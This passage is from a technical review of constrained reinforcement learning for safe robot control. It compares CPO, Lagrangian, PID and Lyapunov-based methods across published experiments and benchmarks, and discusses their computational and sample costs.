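The main baseline was a Lagrangian method with the same trust region and line search as CPO. The two algorithms differed only in how they set the multiplier, so any difference in the results must come from that. The baseline started its multiplier at zero. Achiam and colleagues also ran TRPO without a cost limit, and its best policies broke the limits, which confirmed that the limits restricted what the robots could do.

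CPO brought the cost close to the limit in all five tasks, and almost exactly to it in the two point-mass tasks. The Lagrangian baseline usually met the limit by the end of training, but before then its cost was often too high or needlessly low. CPO's better control of cost did not generally reduce its reward.

The difference is clearest in Ant-Circle. The baseline roughly met the limit for about 350 updates, until the ant learned to run. The cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Each update used 100,000 steps, so every policy over the limit ran for at least 200 episodes before the next correction. The earlier updates did not reveal this problem because the ant could not yet run out of the strip at speed.

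In the point-mass tasks, starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the cost within the limit but sometimes reduced the reward substantially. A high starting value may also delay a violation rather than prevent it, as in the earlier worked example.

The multiplier baseline could probably have been stronger. Achiam and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01 and kept 0.01 because it performed better. They did not report trying a higher rate, which might have reduced the swings. The experiment is good evidence that CPO controls cost better than a simple multiplier, but it came three years before the PID version and so could not compare CPO with it.

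Another test replaced the constraint with a fixed penalty of 1, 5 or 50 per unit of cost. In Ant-Circle, a penalty of 1 produced policies with high reward and very high cost, while a penalty of 5 produced policies that avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. A developer would have to search between 1 and 5 for a penalty that worked, with a full training run for each attempt.

### Which cost the curves show

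In four of the five tasks, the published curves show the shaped cost, which adds a safety margin for predicted danger. The fifth, Point-Gather, has 15-step episodes and used the true cost. In the other four, a CPO curve at the limit means the true average cost was at or below the limit, which strengthens the evidence for CPO's safety.

Plotting the shaped cost also makes the comparison with the baseline harder to interpret. Suppose the limit is 10 and the predicted danger adds 4. A baseline policy with a true cost of 9 would have a shaped cost of 13 and appear to violate the limit. A large spike like the one in Ant-Circle may well be a true violation, but smaller spikes may not be. The problem hardly affects Ant-Gather, where the added term had a weight of only 0.01.

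Achiam and colleagues plotted the true cost when they compared CPO with and without shaping. Without shaping, CPO came close to meeting the limit, and shaping removed almost all of the remaining error. That comparison did not include the Lagrangian baseline, so the paper compares the true costs of CPO and that baseline only on Point-Gather.

### CPO on a simulated robot hand

Jain, Kolb and Ravichandar (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, tested CPO independently on a simulated hand with 24 joints. The hand had to pick up a ball and carry it to a target. On the way to the ball, it was supposed to stay inside a cylinder around the straight line from its starting position. Each violation added 0.01 to the episode's total, and the main tests used a limit of 0.25, which allows about 25 violations per episode.

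CPO had fewer violations during training than TRPO at all three cylinder widths. It also had fewer than a version of TRPO that subtracted the cost from the reward. That version may have been a weak baseline because it used a single fixed penalty weight, and the ant's results were sensitive to the size of the penalty. In 500 test runs after training, CPO again had the fewest violations, and every method completed the task at least 95% of the time.

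CPO learned more slowly than TRPO in all three cases, although the paper's abstract describes the number of samples they needed as similar. Tightening the cylinder or the cost limit slowed CPO further. With cost limits of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, CPO stayed within the limit for most, but not all, of training.

Jain and colleagues first trained the hand to imitate 25 human demonstrations, which gave it a sensible initial policy. They hoped the method would make training safe on real hands but left that test to future work. The constraint violations in their tests were departures from a chosen path, which need not harm anything.

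### Lyapunov methods on a grid

Chow and colleagues tested their 2018 method on a robot crossing a grid of 25 × 25 squares. The robot receives a reward of 1,000 for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each move, and 5% of its moves go in a random direction. It can drive through obstacles, but each time step on one adds 1 to its constraint cost. In the standard setting, obstacles cover 30% of the grid and the cost limit is 5.

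In the planning tests, the algorithms knew exactly how the robot would move. They started from the policy with the lowest possible cost. Chow and colleagues varied the share of obstacles from 0 to 50% and averaged the results over 20 trials:

| Method | Met the cost limit? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policy iteration | Yes | Good at every obstacle density |
| Safe value iteration | Yes | Near-optimal with few obstacles, lower with many |
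| Lagrangian | Not with many obstacles | Near-optimal in most settings |
| Stricter substitutes for the limit | Yes | Little better than the starting policy |

The substitutes replaced the limit on total cost with more cautious conditions, such as a limit on the cost of each step. The theorem guarantees that the two Lyapunov algorithms meet the limit in these tests, so their reward is the more informative result. No theorem guarantees that safe policy iteration avoids the kind of stalling seen in the delivery robot example, but it found good policies on these grids.

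In the learning tests, the robot no longer had a model of its actions' effects, and it used neural networks to estimate reward and cost. Its input was either its position or an image of the whole map, and the cost limit was 1 or 5. The Lyapunov versions sometimes earned about as much reward as methods with no cost limit. Once they had found a safe policy, every later policy was also safe.

Chow and colleagues chose the Lagrangian baseline's fixed multiplier through an extensive search. The baseline often earned less reward and was more likely to violate the limit during training. A version that learned its multiplier did about the same or worse.

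However, Chow and colleagues started the learners from random policies to make the tasks harder. A robot moving at random for 100 steps on a grid with 30% obstacles would be on an obstacle for roughly 30 of them, far more than either limit allows. The theorem does not cover an infeasible baseline policy like this. In that case, the formula for the slack gives a negative number, so the Lyapunov condition requires expected cost to fall. This can guide the learner towards a safe policy, but there is no guarantee of how soon. The experiment supports the claim that the method can keep a safe policy safe, but it does not show that learning is safe from the first episode, and early collisions would matter on a real robot.

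### Lyapunov methods with continuous actions

The 2019 preprint *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* and its published version both report the next tests, which used four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In HalfCheetah-Safe, a two-legged robot earns reward for running fast but incurs a cost of 1 for every step on which its speed exceeds 1. The limit on total cost is 50 in an episode of 200 steps, so the robot may exceed that speed on a quarter of the steps.

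The other three tasks came from the CPO paper, but with higher limits:

| Task | Limit in the CPO tests | Limit in the Lyapunov tests (DDPG / PPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 5 | 7 / 7 |
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 4 / 2 |
| Ant-Gather | 0.2 | 10 / 5 |

The Gather limits were between 20 and 50 times as high as before. Each bomb now also reduced the reward, by 10 in Point-Gather and by 20 in Ant-Gather, so even a learner without a cost limit had a reason to avoid bombs. Ant-Gather has only eight bombs, so if each one counts once, no policy could exceed the DDPG limit of 10. Results on these tasks are weak evidence of how well the Lyapunov methods would handle the strict limits in the original tests.

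Chow and colleagues ran each algorithm with ten random seeds. With DDPG on HalfCheetah-Safe and the two Gather tasks, the Lagrangian method earned much less reward than at least one of the Lyapunov methods. With PPO on the same tasks, it violated the limit during training, while the Lyapunov methods did not.

The Lyapunov methods did less well on Point-Circle. With DDPG, the Lagrangian method earned much more reward but also had more violations. With PPO, the two approaches had similar reward and violations.

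In these tests, Chow and colleagues used SPPO instead of the full CPO algorithm, to avoid the extra computation of the line search and to compare algorithms they could train end to end. Without the line search, SPPO cannot reject an update whose predicted cost is too high. The lower constraint violations with action projection therefore do not show an advantage over CPO as Achiam and colleagues ran it.

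### From the simulator to an office robot

The most realistic test used a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal it could not see, without a map. It sensed nearby obstacles with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The robot trained in a simulated 22 by 18 metre building, with noise in its sensors and movements. The limit applied to the total impact of collisions, so the robot could brush against a wall but not ram it.

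The cost was a rough measure of impact, proportional to the robot's speed at each step when the lidar detected an obstacle within a set distance. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so this cost underweights fast collisions compared with slow ones. The limit was 100, but the printed formula averages speed over the episode, and the real robot's top speed is about 1.9 metres per second. The reported costs must therefore use some other scale, and the limit has no obvious physical meaning.

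Over 50 runs, the Lyapunov methods reached the goal within the impact limit more often than the Lagrangian method or plain DDPG. But at the end of training, every method still exceeded the limit on average. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors, randomness in the task and a limit that may have been too strict. If no policy could meet the limit, the Lyapunov guarantee did not apply even in theory, because it requires a feasible policy.

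The trained policies were then tested in a larger simulated building, 60 by 47 metres, with goals up to 15 metres away. All methods succeeded less often as the distance grew, but the Lyapunov methods kept their advantage in success rate and had lower collision costs.

Chow and colleagues put a policy trained with action projection on a real Fetch robot, which weighs 150 kilograms. The robot travelled 500 metres through an office, completing 12 tasks five times each. It avoided furniture and people, and several times it stopped when it found no clear path. It also wobbled, which it had not done in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped on the floor.

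The robot in the office test ran a finished policy. According to the paper's appendix, safety during training matters because developers would run intermediate policies on the robot to collect more data, but the reported training results come from the simulator. The office test was also small, with only 60 trips. Even if none included a collision, the true collision rate could be as high as 5% per trip, since a robot with that rate would complete 60 trips without a collision about 5% of the time. The race car that Vignola and colleagues tested learned on real hardware, but with a different method.

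### What the authors chose

The authors chose the tasks, limits and baselines, and tuned the algorithms on the tasks they reported. Achiam and colleagues found that one setting for estimating cost advantages made CPO overestimate the cost gradient for the ant and humanoid, which led to unsafe steps. They tried three values and used one that worked. Such tuning is ordinary in a simulator, but on a physical robot the unsafe runs would add to the harm done during training.

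Chow and colleagues searched more widely, varying each algorithm's learning rates, batch size, KL penalty and a setting for the advantage estimates. They also tried versions with and without natural gradients and the cost-only recovery step. Two values for each of these six choices would give 64 combinations. They reported the best combination for each algorithm, judged by its return and, to some degree, by how well it met the limit. This gave the baselines a fair chance, but the curves omit any violations in the other runs.

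The curves also average over runs, which can hide further violations. For example, if the limit is 10, and two of ten runs have a cost of 20 while the other eight have a cost of 7.5, the average is exactly at the limit even though two runs have twice the permitted cost.

These tests can show that a method is able to keep the average cost near a limit on a particular task with suitable settings. They reveal little about how often it would do so on a new machine, where the developer has no earlier runs to learn from.

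## Comparisons on shared benchmarks, and what explains the violations

A shared benchmark gives every method the same robots, tasks and cost limit, which makes it harder for researchers to choose tasks that suit their own method. On these benchmarks, Lagrangian methods have generally kept closer to the limit than CPO, the reverse of the result in the original CPO tests. There is much less evidence on Lyapunov methods, and the most direct comparison dates from 2021.

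### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Ray and colleagues introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, in 2019. It has three robots: Point, which can only turn and move forwards or backwards; Car, which has two separately driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs and must first learn to walk. Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of goals. Each combination of robot and objective has two levels of difficulty, which makes 18 constrained tasks.

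By default, the cost is 1 for every step on which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a marked hazard, touching a moving object or pressing the wrong button. The layout changes at random at the start of each episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe route. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the usual limit on the undiscounted total cost is 25, which allows unsafe behaviour on 2.5% of steps.

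The software that Safety Gym relied on lost support after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the benchmark and added two robots (a racing car and a four-legged ant), tasks that use only camera images, and tasks for teams of robots. It also added velocity tasks, which reward a robot for moving quickly under a speed constraint. Scores on the old and new versions are not strictly comparable because the rebuild adjusted the Point and Car robots to reduce wobbling. *GUARD* (2023) is another benchmark built on Safety Gym, designed to let researchers add their own algorithms.

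### CPO against Lagrangian methods in 2019

Ray and colleagues trained CPO and two Lagrangian methods on all 18 tasks, with three random seeds per task. One Lagrangian method used PPO as its learner and the other used TRPO, on which CPO is also based. The table shows results averaged over the tasks, as multiples of what PPO scored with no cost limit. "Excess cost" is how far the final policy's cost exceeded 25, and "cost rate" is the average cost per step over all of training.

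| Method | Return | Excess cost at the end | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

If PPO finished a task with a cost of 125, an excess of 0.59 would mean a cost of 84, more than three times the limit. CPO earned much more reward than the Lagrangian methods, but Ray and colleagues rank any policy that breaks the limit below every policy that meets it. Joshua Achiam was first author on the CPO paper and a joint lead author on this benchmark, so bias against CPO is unlikely to explain the result.

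"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" attributed CPO's violations to approximation errors, and inferred that its tasks were harder than the ones used to test CPO in 2017. But the Lagrangian methods also rely on approximate estimates. CPO likely did worse at meeting the limit because it recalculates its weight on cost from scratch at each update, whereas a Lagrange multiplier accumulates past violations. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and CPO's predictions are always 5 too low. It aims for 25 and gets 30, then plans a reduction of 5 and gets 30 again. A multiplier keeps rising as long as the measured cost is above 25, so it eventually corrects a constant error.

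CPO may also tend to underestimate cost in the policies it selects. The update maximises reward among policies that appear to meet the limit, which favours those whose cost is underestimated.

Two details of the experiment also put CPO at a disadvantage. Ray and colleagues left out the learned danger predictor that had given CPO a safety margin in most of the 2017 tests. They also tuned the algorithms by hand and warned that the results may not be the best each could achieve.

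Every method performed poorly on Doggo. CPO exceeded the cost limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did. The Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit but achieved at most 5% of PPO's return. The same robot learned to walk well without a cost limit, so the difficulty was learning to walk and avoid hazards at the same time.

### A Lyapunov method on the same tasks

Sikchi and colleagues compared these approaches with two Lyapunov methods on 12 Safety Gym tasks, leaving out the button tasks. Each run had 20 million steps, and they averaged over three seeds. One of the Lyapunov methods was SDDPG with action projection, and the other was their own, Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization (LBPO). LBPO's logarithmic barrier, introduced earlier, adds this penalty at each visited state:

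−β log( ε − [Q_C(s, π(s)) − Q_C(s, π_B(s))] )

The square brackets contain the rise in expected future cost when the new policy π replaces the baseline π_B for one action. The slack ε is the constant version, (1−γ)(d − J_C(π_B)), and β sets the strength of the penalty.

At the baseline, the penalty's slope is β/ε times the slope of the expected cost, so the barrier works like a Lagrange multiplier of β/ε. The paper used β = 0.005 for most tasks. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 25, the weight on cost would be:

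| Baseline's cost return | Slack ε | Weight on cost, β/ε |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 24.9 | 0.001 | 5 |

Unlike an ordinary multiplier, this weight rises before the policy breaks the limit. LBPO also has a trust region and a line search like CPO's, but its line search checks the Lyapunov condition. The barrier is undefined once a policy exceeds the limit, and the published pseudo-code has no step for this case.

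The next table gives averages of the paper's task-by-task results. A policy counts as unsafe if its cost exceeds 25, and returns are multiples of PPO's return, with negative values counted as zero. BACKTRACK is a simple method the paper introduced to test the role of the recovery step.

| Method | Unsafe policies, all 12 tasks | Unsafe policies, 8 Point and Car tasks | Final return, 8 Point and Car tasks |
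|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 54% | 53% | 0.47 |
| CPO | 37% | 55% | 0.21 |
| SDDPG | 33% | 49% | 0.30 |
| BACKTRACK | 46% | 68% | 0.45 |
| LBPO | 4% | 6% | 0.38 |

The averages over all 12 tasks make CPO and SDDPG look better than they should because they include the four Doggo tasks. Neither method ran an unsafe policy on those tasks, but no safe method earned more than 8% of PPO's return there, and a robot that barely moves is unlikely to hit anything. On the other eight tasks, CPO was no safer than PPO-Lagrangian by this measure and earned less than half as much reward.

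LBPO's safety advantage remains when the Doggo tasks are excluded. On the other tasks, it had about a tenth as many unsafe policies as PPO-Lagrangian and earned about four fifths as much reward. The reward gap was larger on some tasks. On PointGoal1, the easier goal task for the Point robot, LBPO's return was 11 and PPO-Lagrangian's was 19.

There are several reasons for caution:

- All the safe methods started from the same policy, which the team had already trained to minimise cost. The violations during this earlier training are not in the table. The paper suggests that a simple hand-designed policy could replace it on a real robot.
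- On PointGoal2, even training on cost alone did not produce a safe policy. LBPO's theory did not apply there, and 34% of its policies were unsafe.
- The original code for SDDPG was unavailable, so Sikchi and colleagues wrote their own version. It copied each corrected policy into a new network, and they blame errors in this copying for many of its violations.
- They tried four values of β and used a higher one on three of the tasks.

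The safe start may also explain part of the difference from the 2019 results, in which CPO earned far more reward than the Lagrangian methods, and Sikchi and colleagues give this explanation. It is less clear why a better start would leave CPO with a lower return after 20 million steps, so differences in implementation or tuning may also have mattered.

### How much the recovery step explains

Sikchi and colleagues suspected that the recovery step in CPO and SDDPG, rather than the constrained update, was keeping the cost near the limit. They tested this with BACKTRACK, which removes the constrained update. It maximises only reward if the latest policy is safe, and minimises only cost if the policy is unsafe.

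Such a rule produces policies that repeatedly cross the limit. Suppose a reward step raises the cost by 6 and a recovery step lowers it by 2. Starting from 24, the next policies have costs of 30, 28, 26 and 24, and then the cycle repeats. Three quarters of the policies exceed the limit, although the average cost is only 27.

On several tasks, BACKTRACK's share of unsafe policies was close to CPO's, for example 85% compared with 79% on PointGoal1 and 19% compared with 14% on PointPush1. BACKTRACK earned more reward than CPO on six of the eight Point and Car tasks and almost the same on the other two. CPO and SDDPG also took many recovery steps in their first 400 updates, often about as many as BACKTRACK. Sikchi and colleagues concluded that the recovery step is enough to explain the performance of CPO and SDDPG.

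Their own figures support a weaker conclusion, that the constrained update seems to prevent some violations, although the recovery step probably accounts for much of the reduction. BACKTRACK had more unsafe policies than CPO on seven of the eight tasks, and more than SDDPG on six. The largest gap was on CarPush2, where 79% of BACKTRACK's policies were unsafe, against 49% for CPO and 23% for SDDPG. With three seeds, any single gap could be chance, but most of the gaps are in the same direction. Running CPO without its recovery step would have tested the contribution of each part more directly.

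Another experiment examined errors in the cost estimates. A point starts at the centre of a plane and moves for ten steps with random noise. The reward and the cost at each step both equal the point's distance from the centre, and the total cost is limited to 2. Any gain in reward therefore raises the cost by the same amount. Sikchi and colleagues trained each method for 100 rounds with different numbers of samples for estimating cost, and averaged the results over five seeds.

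As the number of samples fell, violations rose quickly for CPO and SDDPG but much less for LBPO. This fits the approximation-error explanation, since LBPO's barrier leaves a margin for error. The paper plots only violations for this test, so it doesn't show how much that margin reduced reward.

### Newer results on Safety-Gymnasium

OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, an undated results page from a library of safe learning algorithms, gives final costs after 10 million steps with a limit of 25. The counts and averages below come from its table of six velocity tasks and eight navigation tasks:

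| Method | Velocity tasks within the limit | Navigation tasks within the limit | Average cost on navigation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6 of 6 | 0 of 8 | 40 |
| PCPO | 6 of 6 | 1 of 8 | 43 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 33 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 of 6 | 2 of 8 | 29 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 6 of 6 | 2 of 8 | 30 |
| TRPO with a PID multiplier | 6 of 6 | 4 of 8 | 24 |

CPO stayed within the cost limit when the cost came from the robot's own speed, but not when it came from randomly placed obstacles. Speed is probably easier to predict and control, so this pattern also fits the approximation-error explanation. The navigation results agree with the 2019 finding. With TRPO as the learner, a plain Lagrange multiplier kept the cost closer to the limit than CPO did, and a PID multiplier kept it closer still. However, many of the costs vary widely. For example, PPO-Lagrangian's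 cost on CarButton1 was 56 with a standard deviation of 90.

A much simpler method in the same table ends an episode when the cost budget runs out, so the total cost can't go above 25. With TRPO as the learner, it earned more reward than CPO on six of the eight navigation tasks. A simulator can stop an episode at any moment, but a real machine would need a safe way to stop.

*CSPO* (2026) compared 12 methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds. Its algorithm adds a correction to a Lagrangian method whenever the predicted cost exceeds the limit. To a first approximation, the smallest change in the policy's parameters that removes a violation is the violation divided by the length of the cost gradient, so a violation of 5 needs a change of 0.5 if the gradient has length 10, but 2.5 if it has length 2. CSPO therefore makes the correction weaker when cost is more sensitive to the parameters.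 A setting α, 0.3 for navigation, determines how much of the violation each correction aims to remove.

These are the final return and cost on the four navigation tasks:

| Method | CarButton | CarGoal | PointButton | PointGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 0.7 / 23.4 | 27.1 / 24.0 | 10.2 / 24.4 | 23.8 / 23.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.5 / 25.8 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 21.8 / 22.0 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | −1.4 / 32.7 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 1.4 / 24.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 |
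| CPO | 0.9 / 33.3 | 26.7 / 27.4 | 7.0 / 25.0 | 22.6 / 26.9 |
| C-TRPO | 0.7 / 34.8 | 23.1 / 28.3 | 6.5 / 28.9 | 19.3 / 24.8 |

CPO did better here than in the OmniSafe table. It exceeded the limit by 2 or 3 on the goal tasks and met it on PointButton. C-TRPO, whose trust region is meant to keep the policy away from the limit, still exceeded it on three of the four tasks.

The comparison also included IPO, which puts a logarithmic barrier on the overall cost instead of on each state. IPO finished above the limit on eight of the nine tasks, so a barrier alone doesn't explain LBPO's low violations. *CSPO* notes that IPO needs a feasible starting policy, which LBPO had in the 2021 tests.

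*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) switches between raising reward and lowering cost, much as BACKTRACK does, but it starts lowering cost well before the average cost reaches the limit. It divides each episode's cost by the limit and counts anything above 1 as 1. It then compares the results with a reference distribution chosen in advance, which sets acceptable shares of episodes with no cost and of episodes over the limit, and a spread of costs for the rest. With the default settings, the costs in that spread average about 29% of the limit, or about 7 when the limit is 25. If the observed costs are too far from the reference, the learner works only on lowering cost until they return to an acceptable range.

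SteinGate uses CPO as its underlying optimiser. The table compares the two over the last fifth of training, with six seeds. The returns are averages over only the episodes that stayed within the limit.

| Task | Episodes within the limit: CPO / SteinGate | Return in those episodes: CPO / SteinGate |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26% / 99% | 19.2 / 9.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 26% / 99.8% | 22.9 / 12.7 |
| PointCircle1 | 78% / 99% | 47.2 / 46.2 |
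| CarCircle1 | 58% / 99.7% | 18.2 / 16.8 |

SteinGate earned only about half as much reward as CPO on the goal tasks, but only slightly less on the circle tasks. CPO limits only the average cost, while SteinGate aims for much lower costs. Running CPO with a lower limit would show how much of the improvement comes from aiming for lower costs and how much from comparing whole distributions.

SteinGate also remained safe on CarGoal1 with only 8 episodes per update, although its results varied more than with 16 or 32. Changing the number of episodes per update also changed the number of updates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sample size.

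Chemingui and colleagues prove that an update keeps the risk within its budget with high probability. The theorem requires a safety margin proportional to the distance from the reference distribution, so the margin is zero when the observed costs match the reference. The pseudo-code also doesn't impose this margin on the update. It only chooses between the two modes. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

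The results from OmniSafe, *CSPO* and Chemingui and colleagues include no Lyapunov method, so they can't show whether LBPO's violation rate would still be low compared with newer methods or in independent tests.

### Why the rankings differ

These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. On PointGoal1, for example, CPO's final average cost was 27 to 29 in the tables from *CSPO* and OmniSafe, slightly above the limit of 25. Yet Chemingui and colleagues found that 74% of its late episodes were over the limit, and Sikchi and colleagues counted 79% of its policies as unsafe. The studies used different versions of the task and different starting policies, but a method that stays slightly above the limit would produce both a small average excess and a high rate of violations.

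Three invented training runs with a limit of 25 show how far the measures can diverge:

- **Run A:** every policy has a cost of 26.
- **Run B:** one policy in ten has a cost of 150, and the rest, including the last, have a cost of 10.
- **Run C:** the first half of the policies have a cost of 60 and the second half have a cost of 20.

| Measure | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the final policy | 26 | 10 | 20 |
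| Share of unsafe policies | 100% | 10% | 50% |
| Average cost over training | 26 | 24 | 40 |
| Average excess over the limit | 1 | 12.5 | 17.5 |

Run A is the worst by the first two measures and the best by the last. Run C looks good if we check only the final policy, but it caused the most harm during training.

A method's final cost doesn't show how often it exceeded the limit during training. In the tests from *CSPO*, PPO-Lagrangian's final cost on PointGoal was 22, but its average cost had been over the limit in 112 training epochs of 20,000 steps each. CSPO's was over the limit in 66. The paper measures violation frequency only after the first 30% of training, which leaves out the period when the policy has had the least training. Its table of recovery times doesn't include CPO.

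Ray and colleagues recommend measuring safety during training by the average cost per step over the whole run. This counts every unsafe step, even in episodes that stay within the limit, because those steps cause harm too. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, a rate of 0.025 or less means the average cost per training episode was within the limit. They acknowledge that a run with large swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one.

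This is the most relevant of these measures for a robot that wears a little with each collision, because the damage adds up even when the policy stays within its limit. If harm begins only above a threshold, the excess over the limit is more informative.

Ray and colleagues also point out that a learner with no model that discards its old data must keep having accidents to learn how to avoid them. CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and LBPO all learn this way, and a better update rule would not remove the problem. Ray and colleagues suggest methods that store past experience or learn a model of the environment to reduce it.

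## What each method costs in computation, data and caution

The methods also differ in how much computation an update takes, how much data they need, and how much reward they give up to stay within the limit.

### Computation

A Lagrangian method adds only a multiplier and a cost critic (a network that estimates future cost) to an ordinary learner. Even several cost critics add little computing time, because a graphics processor can evaluate them in parallel. Going from one cost critic to 16 in Cheng and colleagues' diffusion method increased the computing time per step by only about 9%.

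For a policy network with a million parameters, the matrix H in CPO's update has 10¹² entries. Storing them would take 4 terabytes at four bytes each, and inverting the matrix directly would take on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. CPO avoids both with the conjugate gradient method, in which each product of H with a vector takes about as much computation as a few gradient calculations. CPO needs two results, H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b, so at ten iterations each, an update takes 20 of these products. The line search then evaluates the policy a few more times.

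*CAPSULE* (2026) calls this overhead substantial, but its size depends on the method used for comparison. A Lagrangian method built on TRPO also uses conjugate gradients, but it combines the reward and cost gradients first, so it solves for one vector per update instead of two. A Lagrangian method built on PPO does not use conjugate gradients.

Each additional cost limit adds a conjugate gradient solve to CPO, and the explicit formula for the multipliers no longer applies. *LOCU* (2026) keeps the rest of the calculation small by searching only among combinations of the reward direction and the cost directions. With five limits, the search has at most six unknowns, however large the network is. It also skips any limit that no step within the trust region could reach.

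Cheng and colleagues timed several methods side by side. The ratios between the training times are more informative than the times themselves:

| Method | Safety Gym tasks | MuJoCo tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7.3 s | 18.6 s |
| Soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier | 10.5 s | 23.9 s |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which estimates a set of safe states | 9.5 s | 23.3 s |
| Diffusion policy with an augmented Lagrangian | 28.6 s | 67.4 s |

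Estimating a safe set took about as long as updating a multiplier. The choice of policy affected the time much more, with the diffusion method taking nearly four times as long as PPO-Lagrangian. The comparison includes neither CPO nor the Lyapunov methods for cost limits.

For problems with finitely many states, the alternative to Lyapunov iteration is the dual linear programme, which finds the best feasible policy in one large calculation. Chow and colleagues give its complexity as |X|³|A|³, where |X| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. One Lyapunov iteration takes about |X||A|³ + |X|²|A|² operations. On their grid, with 625 states and 4 actions, that is about 6 million operations per iteration, against about 16 billion for the linear programme. Ignoring constant factors, which these formulas leave out, the Lyapunov method takes less computation if it converges within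 about 2,500 iterations.

The figure of 6 million fits safe value iteration better than safe policy iteration, which also has to evaluate each policy in full. Chow and colleagues give the number of operations for that evaluation as the longest episode length times |X|². With 200-step episodes, this adds about 78 million operations per iteration, which lowers the break-even point to about 200 iterations. The linear programme also finds an optimal policy, whereas Lyapunov updates can stop improving before they reach one.

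Action projection corrects each action with a short formula that takes very little computation. But the formula requires the action that the baseline policy would take, and the baseline is usually the previous corrected policy, which depends on the policy before it. After 100 updates, the robot might have to run 100 networks to choose one action. Copying each corrected policy into a single new network avoids this but introduces errors, as it did in tests by Sikchi and colleagues.

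Certifying a region on a grid takes by far the most computation when the system has many state variables. With 100 cells per axis, a system with two variables has 10⁴ cells and one with six has 10¹². A computer that checked a million cells per second would finish the first in a hundredth of a second and the second in about 12 days. The learner also has to repeat the check whenever the policy or model changes. Splitting only the cells that fail helps, but Wei and colleagues still needed 9.5 hours to certify a robot arm with eight variables this way.

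### Fresh data and stored data

Every CPO update needs a new batch of data from the current policy (on-policy data). Lagrangian and Lyapunov methods can instead use algorithms such as DDPG, which reuse stored data (off-policy data).

Reusing data can reduce harm even if the cost limit stays the same. Suppose the limit allows 25 unsafe steps in every 1,000. A learner that trains for 10 million steps at this limit takes 250,000 unsafe steps, while one that learns the same task in 1 million steps takes 25,000.

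The drawback of reusing old data is that it comes from earlier policies. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* reports that the DDPG versions tended to learn faster than the PPO versions on three of the four simulated tasks, but the PPO versions controlled violations better and could meet lower limits. Cheng and colleagues warn that the mismatch between stored data and the current policy magnifies errors in the cost estimates, which then make the multiplier oscillate. Still, their off-policy method earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian, with lower constraint cost and far fewer interactions.

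Using less data doesn't always save time. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), PPO often reached strong performance sooner than two methods that reuse data, because it learned from 2,048 simulated environments at once. These tests had no safety limits. A developer with one physical robot can't collect data in parallel, so the number of interactions matters more.

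### The price of a strict limit

Theory gives a precise answer for problems with a finite number of states S and actions A. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, studied a learner that can ask a simulator for the outcome of any action in any state. It has to return a policy whose reward is within ε of the best feasible policy's. Under relaxed feasibility, the returned policy may exceed the cost limit by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, it may not exceed the limit at all. Apart from constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples needed are:

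relaxed: SA / ((1−γ)³ ε²)

strict: SA / ((1−γ)⁵ ε² ζ²)

Here ζ, the Slater constant, is the largest margin by which any policy can stay below the limit. The relaxed figure is the same as for a problem with no cost limit, and the strict one is larger by a factor of 1/((1−γ)ζ)². With γ = 0.99, this factor is 100 if ζ = 10 and 10,000 if ζ = 1. Vaswani and colleagues proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this factor in the hardest problems.

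The extra samples make a safety margin possible. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) obtains similar results for a learner that has to collect its data by running episodes of H steps. For strict feasibility, its algorithm aims for a cost of d − Δ instead of the limit d. One way to reach this lower cost is to follow the safest policy in a share Δ/ζ of episodes and the best feasible policy in the rest. An episode's reward is at most H, so this loses at most HΔ/ζ in reward. The loss stays within ε/2 if Δ is at most εζ/(2H).

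For example, with H = 100, ζ = 10 and ε = 1, the largest margin is 0.05. Under relaxed feasibility, the algorithm can instead loosen the limit by ε/2, or 0.5. The strict version therefore has to estimate costs ten times as precisely, which takes about 100 times as many samples.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same factor of 1/ζ² when the goal is long-run average reward. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) similarly tightens several limits, and ζ is then the largest margin by which one policy can stay below all of them at once.

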